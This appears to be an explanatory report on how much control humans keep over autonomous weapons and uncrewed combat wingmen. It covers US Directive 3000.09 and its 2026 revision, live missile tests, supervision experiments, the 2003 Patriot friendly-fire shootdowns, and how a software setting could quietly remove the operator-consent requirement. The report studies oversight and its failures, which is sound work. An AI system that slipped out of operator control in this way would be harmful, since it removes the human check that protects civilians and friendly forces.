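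Late decisions work better in this example because the important information arrives late. Suppose instead that both aircraft are enemies and that jamming cuts the link at second 45. With direct selection or approval, the wingman can't fire and may be shot down. With a veto, the outcome depends on whether the software stops the countdown when the link fails. Only advance authorisation reliably produces the result the pilot wanted. An air force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a good reason to choose it, although it leaves the human knowing the least about the target.

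### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on these arrangements. It distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target.

A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, determine when to fire, and guide the missile.

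US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, used "human operator" instead of "operator". The change probably means little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

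Direct selection and approval are both semi-autonomous, even though with approval the software may do everything except consent. A veto makes the weapon operator-supervised.

Advance authorisation is harder to classify because the classification depends on how the operator describes the target. The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, but excludes a general class of targets or a type of aircraft. A pilot who sees two aircraft on the radar and orders the wingman to attack them has selected a specific group, so the wingman is semi-autonomous. If the pilot permits attacks on any hostile fighter in a designated area, the wingman selects the targets and is autonomous.

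Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how this distinction can fail. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Aircraft move much faster than tanks, so the term "particular flight" could lose its meaning within a minute or two if the aircraft split up and others join them.

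### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed or uncrewed vehicles against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An uncrewed wingman that automatically shoots down missiles aimed at itself might therefore need no senior review if its operator could stop it. The exemption is less certain to cover automatic fire at a crewed fighter, because it has a person inside.

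Approved weapons need a new review if changes to their algorithms, missions or expected targets take them outside the earlier approval. This could matter for the CCAs, whose mission software the Air Force wants to be able to replace quickly. Officials would have to judge whether new software changes how the aircraft selects targets or only how it flies towards them.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, even if they can do more. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a family of small drones that includes the one an Apache launched in February 2026. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The drone was therefore reportedly being used with human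 approval of each target, although it could operate with only a veto or advance authorisation. Commanders are not allowed to move a weapon into an autonomous role without the required review, but an outsider could not tell from the hardware whether they had done so.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision mostly clarified the review process and imposed no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

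### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation.

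The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every attack, though it is often read that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 version.

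Other parts of the directive make the rule more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The services also have to test the weapon under realistic conditions and train its operators.

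Advance authorisation could meet all these requirements if the limits were tight enough and the operator understood them. So people can exercise human judgment, as the directive uses the term, before the mission, when they choose where and how to use the weapon. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying any.

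### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the definitions above are from the 2023 version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would keep such a quick revision from endangering American and allied troops.

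The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it as needed. Giving an operator a veto would fit this definition, but the memorandum does not specify which arrangement is acceptable.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

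These requirements are much more specific than the directive, but they still call for supervision, not approval of each shot. A wingman whose operator can veto its attacks could satisfy them. They would be harder to satisfy with a wingman that continues to attack after jamming has cut its link, since its operator could no longer stop it. The draft also encourages the use of more autonomous weapons, and it assigns much of the testing to DOT&E, the office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

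### What is known about live firings

The best-documented live shot from an uncrewed wingman took place at the Woomera range in South Australia, where an MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 and destroyed a flying target. Chen, in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Live Fires Amraam, Secures Follow-On Order*, dates the shot to 8 December 2025, the day before it was announced. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) called the MQ-28 "one of the first" collaborative combat aircraft to hit an aerial target with a live weapon.

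The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) reports that an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled the Ghost Bat, and that a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter supplied the targeting data. The Ghost Bat therefore did not carry out the whole kill chain alone, since a crewed aircraft helped find and track the target.

The accounts differ about the later steps:

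- Boeing (2025) called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement" that showed the drone's "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities".
- Air Data News' *Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot* reports that the Wedgetail operator held "engagement authority" throughout.
- Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat UAV Carried Out its First Combat Launch of AIM-120* mentions only that the operator ensured safety and supervised the flight.
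- Army Recognition's *Australian Ghost Bat drone fires AIM-120 missile in first Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes an autonomous launch with supervision from the Wedgetail.

These accounts are compatible if the operator permitted the attack and the software then manoeuvred the drone and launched the missile. That would be approval, and it would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, despite Boeing's wording. But "supervised" could also describe an operator who could veto the attack. Engagement authority is the right to permit an attack, and the operator could have used it seconds before launch or when setting up the test. Approval seems most likely, but the accounts don't prove it.

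The test also made target selection very easy. Everyone knew that a target drone would be on the range, and no friendly aircraft with a broken radio was flying next to it. The shot is good evidence that the three aircraft could share a track and launch a missile, but little evidence of how the team would choose between targets in a war.

We can learn less from the American firings, both at digital targets. In its announcement of the YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". It also reserved the decision for a human, but "oversight" is a weaker word that could describe a pilot approving each shot, holding a veto, or setting limits beforehand.

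### The case for a human decision on each attack

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", it has no agreed definition. Most people in the debate accept that humans should control weapons, but they disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack.

The legal argument for having a person decide on each attack begins with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both judgments depend on the circumstances. It may be lawful to shoot down an enemy bomber over the sea but not two minutes later, when the wreck would fall on a town. A pilot who gave permission half an hour earlier could not have weighed the risk to the town.

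Advance authorisation may also make it harder to assign responsibility. If a pilot approves an attack on a friendly aircraft, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether the decision was reasonable. If the pilot authorised the attack in advance, the pilot can blame the software for misidentifying the aircraft, and the programmer can blame the pilot for using the software in the wrong place. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we may not be able to fairly hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

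Others object on moral grounds to letting machines decide to kill, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, asked journalists in October 2026, "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" The UN Secretary-General calls this a "moral red line".

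### The case for control through limits

Defenders of earlier control reply that militaries have never decided on every target at the last moment. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks those it finds. Its operators exercise control when they decide where and when to send it, which amounts to authorising its attacks in advance.

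Some argue that a pilot's decision is not necessarily informed just because it comes late. In long-range air combat, a pilot usually sees only a symbol and a label on a display. If the software wrongly labels an aircraft hostile and the pilot has no other information, the pilot's approval does little to prevent the mistake. It is also doubtful that a busy pilot would really judge each of the software's proposals.

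Limits on the target, area and time can reduce the risk in a way that planners can estimate. If the software attacks every aircraft that it takes for an enemy, the expected number of wrong attacks is roughly

E = d × A × T × p

where d is the number of friendly or civilian aircraft that enter each square kilometre per hour, A is the area, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the software mistakes such an aircraft for an enemy. The pilot's box covers 1,200 square kilometres, and the authorisation lasts half an hour. Suppose 0.5 such aircraft enter each 1,000 square kilometres per hour and the software misidentifies 5 percent of them:

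E = 0.0005 × 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015

That is about one wrong attack in 67 patrols. Halving both the area and the time would cut it to about one in 270. A commander can set these limits calmly on the ground, and jamming can't remove them once they are in the drone's software.

### Replies, and where the disagreement lies

The commander chooses A and T but can only estimate d and p. If airliners have to divert through the box and traffic rises tenfold, the expected number becomes 0.15, or about one wrong attack in seven patrols. The commander may not learn of the diversion until it is too late. The same mistake may also recur across aircraft. If the software mistakes every friendly aircraft with a failed radio for an enemy, every wingman with that software will do the same. An overall error rate of 5 percent can include a type of case in which the software is always wrong.

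Defenders can respond by shortening the authorisation. If it lasts ten minutes instead of 30, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.05 even with the tenfold traffic. But the operator must then renew the authorisation more often and needs a working link to do so. With very narrow limits, such as one flight of aircraft for the next two minutes, advance authorisation is almost the same as selecting the target directly.

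The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, combined the two approaches in 2021. It recommended bans on autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, area and duration. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) likewise treats human control, design limits and oversight throughout a weapon's life as safeguards that militaries can use together.

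A Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026 shows why limiting where a weapon can select targets may not be enough. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation that found operators directed the drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and its software then selected the object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Three civilians died. A person had chosen the small area, but it was full of civilians. The strike is also weak evidence that autonomy was to blame, since the people who sent the drone to a petrol station might well have approved the same target by hand, and a rule about who makes the last decision can't prevent an attack that the humans want to carry out.

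CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, because software increasingly takes part in it long before a weapon is launched. In a fighter team, one program might merge the radar tracks, another rank the threats and a third assign them to wingmen. The pilot's decision on each attack is then worth much more if the pilot can also see the contacts the software rejected and has a source of information besides the software's label.

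Relying on limits set in advance seems easiest to justify against incoming missiles, which carry nobody and leave little time to decide. It is much harder to justify against crewed aircraft near civilian traffic. An air force could therefore authorise an uncrewed wingman in advance to shoot down missiles but require a pilot's approval for anything that might have a crew. The software would then have to identify the target to determine whether approval was needed, so if it mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile, the wingman could fire without the pilot's approval.

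## How much one person can supervise, and how well

An operator who must approve a wingman's attacks can judge them only while paying attention to that wingman. With several wingmen, the operator also has to notice which one needs a decision, perhaps while flying a fighter. Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, but the evidence on how well that person supervises them comes from simulator experiments and accidents in combat.

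### The fan-out estimate

*Fan-out* is the number of vehicles that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure it for robots. It depends on neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used as a measure of autonomy: the longer an operator can ignore a robot, the more autonomous it is. The usual formula is

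fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without help. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right again, including the time to understand the problem and choose a solution. If a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the result is

60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

An operator supervising five drones spends 15 seconds on each in turn while the other four fly alone. After the operator has attended to the other four, a minute has passed and the first drone needs help again.

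Five drones, each needing a 15-second interaction, fill the whole 75-second cycle and leave the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. Four drones would keep this operator busy 80 percent of the time and three 60 percent, so three may be more sensible than five even if everything runs smoothly.

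### How waiting lowers the estimate

In practice, drones rarely need help one at a time. One may have to wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the example becomes

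60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

The formula counts the time a drone spends waiting for the operator as time the operator spends working. This makes the estimate conservative, because an operator could supervise more drones by letting them all wait longer. How long they can acceptably wait depends on what they are doing. A 15-second delay matters little to a drone circling over an empty field, but a drone flying towards a missile launcher might be destroyed in that time.

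The formula also assumes identical vehicles with independent jobs, but drones that fight the same enemy tend to need help at the same time. If a missile launcher appears and four drones each need 15 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits 45 seconds. The estimate is therefore probably too high for combat, and Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit.

Newer research also suggests that the common estimates are too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. As a rough example, if a drone needs 15 seconds of attention and can then manage alone for 60, the basic formula gives 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. If a nervous pilot checks each drone after 30 seconds,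 the formula gives only 30 ÷ 15 + 1 = 3. A pilot who thinks a drone can manage for 90 seconds leaves it waiting 30 seconds for help.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, notes that the older models cover only one-to-one interaction. A pilot who calls a single play for four drones might therefore supervise more of them than the formula gives, at least until one needs separate attention.

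### Supervising drones from a fighter

The examples so far assume that the operator has no other job. A fighter pilot also has to fly, watch the radar, talk on the radio and stay alive. If this takes half the pilot's attention, the three drones in the example become 1.5, which in practice means one. To supervise two, the number the US Air Force planned for each fighter, the pilot would need drones that can manage alone for 90 seconds instead of 60:

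0.5 × (90 ÷ 30 + 1) = 2

Even this is somewhat optimistic, because pilots can't divide their attention so evenly. An enemy that forces the pilot to turn hard also creates decisions for the drones, so flying and supervising become urgent at the same time. A pilot who spends 40 seconds evading a missile may not supervise anything during that time.

The obvious solution is to add a second crew member, which some air forces are considering. Chinese concepts pair drones with a two-seat J-20. In Australia's Ghost Bat missile test, the operator was aboard a crewed radar aircraft and did not have to fly it. The Apache pilots whose workload stayed within the Army's limit in the 2009 study also flew a two-seat helicopter, so their results are weak evidence about the workload of a pilot alone in an F-22.

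A person who only supervises could handle three drones in the example. But the two crew members must also talk to each other, because the pilot needs to know where the drones are and what they are about to do. If this adds ten seconds to each interaction, the estimate falls to

60 ÷ (15 + 10 + 15) + 1 = 2.5

A second seat also takes up space and puts another person at risk, which partly defeats the purpose of using drones.

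Estimates of how many aircraft one operator can realistically control vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft did by themselves. Early experience with real drones was less encouraging. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, report that earlier attempts to give an operator more vehicles, such as a programme for the Predator, had only "limited success". They also considered the control stations of that time barely good enough for one drone. Software has improved a lot since then, but a claim that "one pilot can control six drones" still means little without details of the task and the pilot's other duties.

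### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Fan-out measures whether an operator can attend to every drone in time, not how good the operator's decisions about them are.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. An operator may approve a wrong proposal, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. The bias is hard to avoid because the advice is usually right. If software labels 20 aircraft on each flight and gets one label in 1,000 wrong, it makes a mistake about once in 50 flights. A pilot who carefully checks every label will therefore find no errors on nearly every flight. As the software improves, checking turns up even fewer errors, and the bias becomes harder to avoid.

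*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Biros and others in which people under a heavy workload relied on automation even when they did not trust it.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* occurs when an operator who has been passively watching takes over slowly or poorly. The name is slightly confusing because the operator is formally still on the loop, with a working link and a way to intervene, but has lost track of what is happening. Freedburg (2017) argues in Breaking Defense that this problem has killed people in cases involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets, when operators couldn't switch quickly enough from monitoring a computer to directing it.

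To take over a drone, a pilot has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, decide what to do and enter a command. If these steps take three, ten, five and two seconds, a drone flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres before it receives the command. A pilot who had been steering it would already know what was happening, which would save much of that time. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Cummings and Mitchell could record when a participant selected a drone, but not when that person understood what was wrong with it.

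Giving operators less to do does not necessarily help them keep track of a situation. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose track under a high workload because tasks compete for their attention, but also under a low one because they get bored.

### Twelve people with four armed drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their waiting-time formula on 12 people, nine of whom had flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy air-defence targets on a schedule. The participants worked in groups of three, and each group had a different version of the software:

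- **Manual:** a table of targets and times.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The researchers measured how long drones waited and why.

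Participants' failure to notice a problem accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. Including the waiting time lowered the fan-out estimates for the busier session by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was 36 percent even for the superactive version, where the software did the arming and firing.

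With the active version, participants kept adjusting the schedule to follow the software's suggestions and lost track of the drones, several of which then needed attention at once. Some suggestions also removed one scheduling conflict but created another. Such software can keep an operator busy and still make supervision worse.

Each group had only three people, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance. The finding that people often fail to notice problems is more convincing because it appeared across the versions.

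### Consent and veto in a search for enemy soldiers

Rebensky and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 41 participants, more than half of whom had no experience with drones. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that searched roads for soldiers, and then had to pick a safe road for a supply convoy. The drones flew by themselves and photographed possible targets. The four conditions differed in who labelled each target as friendly, enemy or neutral.

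In the manual condition, the participant labelled the target. With "advice", the software suggested a label, and with "consent" it filled in the label for the participant to confirm. With "veto", it labelled the target and closed the case, but the participant could go back and change the label. This is weaker than a veto with a countdown, because the human can only correct the software after it has acted.

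Everyone flew one five-minute mission in each condition. The drones missed two targets per mission and, except in the manual condition, mislabeled two of the other 24.

| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

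Consent and veto both made the job easier and improved the overall result. But participants corrected a smaller share of the wrong labels as the software did more. With veto, they corrected the smallest share and found the fewest missed targets.

The overall score hides much of this, because the software was right most of the time on its own. If the score covers all 26 targets, the software alone would have scored about 85 percent. On that assumption, participants in the veto condition corrected only about one of its four mistakes on average, and those in the consent condition did only slightly better.

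Participants caught fewer mistakes in the veto condition, although most said it helped them scan and monitor the drones, which should have given them more time to catch mistakes. Operators' own impressions are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they supervised. Trained crews might do better, but they would also face far more distraction than these participants did at a desk.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

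*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as one person supervises more drones. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that showed a miniature 3D city. They supervised simulated drones as these inspected buildings, and the pilots could plan new routes or steer a drone by hand. Each pilot did three seven-minute sessions, one each with five, ten and 15 drones. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

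| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of the drones fell most when the fleet grew from five drones to ten. Larger fleets still inspected more of the 532 points, roughly 200 with five drones, 380 with ten and 480 with 15. A commander who looked only at the number of points inspected would prefer 15 drones, even though the pilots then knew much less about what each one was doing.

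The pilots also worked differently as the number of drones grew. With five drones, one pilot changed routes so that the fleet would finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, he mainly tried to keep the drones safe and had little attention left for planning. His role had shifted from tasking towards monitoring, although the interface's commands and settings had not changed. Another pilot considered five comfortable but said "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

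Six pilots are too few to establish a general limit. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more drones from the effect of more failures. The limit would probably be lower in combat, since these pilots had no enemy to deal with and no aircraft of their own to fly. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second drone improved target tracking, but operators struggled to manage three or more.

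### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervision can also fail in combat. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system, but its crews had a job similar to supervising an uncrewed wingman. They watched software track and identify objects in the air and had to recognise when it was wrong.

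A battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down the first aircraft, a British Tornado, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The newspaper dates this to 23 March, and US Central Command to 22 March. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later but did not fire. The F-16 responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

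Central Command gave a fairly narrow explanation for the Tornado incident. In a statement that Aerospace Daily & Defense Report quotes, it blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and said that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in line with procedures and the rules of engagement.

The published summary of the Defense Science Board's classified report on the wider system (2005) called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said operators were "trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). This design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine every target. But the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft, so a crew that doubted the software's label had almost nothing to check it against.

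The crews also needed to consider how rare enemies were. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost everything flying over Iraq was American or British. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles pass a battery. The software recognises all ten missiles but also mistakes 1 percent of the aircraft for missiles. Half of its 20 alarms are then false, even though it identifies 99 percent of the aircraft correctly. This is why training crews to trust the software was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

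According to SpaceNews, the Board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. Central Command said that the crew fired. Both can be true. A crew member who fires within seconds because the software has identified an attacking missile does release the weapon, but has little part in choosing the target.

The crews and the automatic mode may not deserve all the blame for the Patriot shootdowns. Ding (2024) includes the shootdowns among four cases in which he considers procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software development central to the risk of accidents, though he does not deny that operators also made mistakes. The weakness was also known beforehand. Past exercises had shown that crews could not positively identify enough aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's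 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Board found the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

The automation also had benefits. The Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Board called their overall performance a substantial success. A crew that took half a minute to check each alarm would have been less likely to hit a friendly aircraft but might have let a missile through.

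### Remedies, and how well they work

The Army's first remedies were mostly procedural. According to Government Executive, the briefing recommended safe areas for friendly aircraft, better communications, and operating the Patriot manually rather than automatically. It also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defence, an autonomous unit is traditionally one that has lost contact with its headquarters, so this may be a warning about isolated crews as much as about automatic firing. The safe areas and better communications are sensible because, unlike manual operation alone, they give crews information that doesn't come from the Patriot's own software.

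Another proposed remedy for drone operators is adaptive assistance, in which the software does more when the operator is busy. Rebensky and colleagues suggest switching between advice and consent as the workload changes. They also suggest showing how confident the software is in each label, so that operators know which ones to check. They did not test either idea.

Related evidence is mixed. The suggestions in Cummings and Mitchell's active version distracted people in the busy session, when they needed help most. The flexible interfaces in the 2005 capture-the-flag game also lost their advantage when participants led eight robots instead of four. But Ernst and colleagues cite a review of 27 papers which found that more automation and displays customised to the user and mission seemed to improve both workload and awareness. The review also recommended avoiding frequent switches between tasks,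 which is hardly possible for a pilot flying a fighter while supervising drones.

Adaptive assistance can also introduce a new kind of mistake. If the software switches from consent to veto during an attack, a pilot who misses the change may think the drone is still waiting for permission.

It is hard to prove that better displays are effective. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the timeline contained the same information as the table but made the drones' schedules much easier to compare. Yet participants who had only the timeline took about as long to deal with a drone as those with the table, although such small groups could have hidden a difference. The pilots in the FleetScape study mostly liked their 3D display and rated its usefulness at 5.3 out of 7. But Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with another display, so we can't tell whether it improved the pilots' awareness.

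An early version of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the rest of the fleet, so the designers made the zoom gentler. Pilots also asked for ways to group drones by building and to see only the errors that the software couldn't solve. Both changes would demand less of the operator's attention, but the second would also hide more of what the software does, so the operator would depend on it to detect its own errors.

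Training might help operators decide when to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants watched a simulated ground robot explore four tunnels and could send it one waypoint in each if they thought it needed help. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who were more willing to let the robot try to solve the problem itself and waited until closer to the failures the researchers had built in.

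This suggests that experience teaches people what a robot can handle, so they interrupt it less, but it is less clear that experience makes them safer supervisors. The study counted an intervention as on time if it came ten seconds after the robot got stuck. That is reasonable in a tunnel, but a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in that time. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their software, and experience with software that nearly always works may also teach operators to wait too long before intervening. Training should therefore include cases in which the software fails.

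### When a role exists only on paper

Procedures may give an operator the right to approve or veto an attack, but the operator can exercise that right only if their judgment can change what the vehicle does. Besides a working cancel button, the operator needs time to use it, enough attention to notice a problem, and a source of information other than the software's own conclusion. The Patriot crews lacked such a source, while the pilots with 15 drones had plenty of information but too little attention to take it all in.

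How often an operator rejects proposals is a useful sign of how carefully they check them, though it can mislead. Suppose software proposes 200 targets over several exercises and gets ten of them wrong. One pilot rejects 12 proposals, including eight of the wrong ones. Another approves all 200. Both have the same role under the procedures, but the second pilot's approval has only added a delay. If the software had made no mistakes, approving everything would have been right, and we could not tell from the rejection rate whether the pilot had checked anything. Instructors can find out by planting mistakes, as Rebensky and colleagues did, and counting how many the pilot catches.

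The result applies only to conditions like those of the test. A pilot may check every proposal on a quiet patrol but accept them all without checking in a battle. Adding drones can also lead a pilot to stop checking, even if the rules stay the same. If each drone proposes a target every 30 seconds and flying takes half the pilot's time, a pilot with two drones has 7.5 seconds for each proposal. A pilot with six drones has 2.5 seconds, about long enough to read the label and press "accept".

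## Why outsiders cannot easily tell what the human does

An air force can at least test how carefully its own pilots check the software's proposals. Outsiders such as treaty inspectors, UN investigators and journalists often can't even find out whether anyone had to approve an attack.

A drone that attacks on a pilot's order can look identical to one that picks its own targets. Suppose a drone's settings include a line that requires a person's consent before each launch. Changing that line from "yes" to "no" turns an operator who approves attacks into one who only monitors them, without changing how the aircraft looks. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that if a weapon already finds, tracks and ranks targets and waits for a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Kallenborn (2025),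 in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose production requires large, conspicuous equipment such as rows of centrifuges.

Weapons on an uncrewed vehicle are easy to see. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles by looking for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon, so most proposed rules concern the human's role instead.

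In a manned-unmanned team, the operator may be in a fighter 50 kilometres from the drone. A crewed aircraft nearby suggests that somebody is supervising, but its pilot could be steering the drone, approving its attacks or out of contact with it. An outsider could not tell which without knowing about the drone's software and hardware and the crew's operating procedures.

### Software

Source code is the best guide to what a drone can do by itself. A reader could learn from it which modes exist, which actions need the operator's consent, how long the operator has to veto an action, and whether that countdown stops when the link fails.

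Suppose the code contains this rule: launch if the target is valid and either consent has arrived or the aircraft is in mode 3. An inspector who finds the rule knows that mode 3 removes the need for consent, but still has to find everything that can switch on mode 3. That might be a cockpit menu, a message over the data link or the mission file that planners load before take-off. The mission file isn't part of the source code, and planners may write a new one for every flight.

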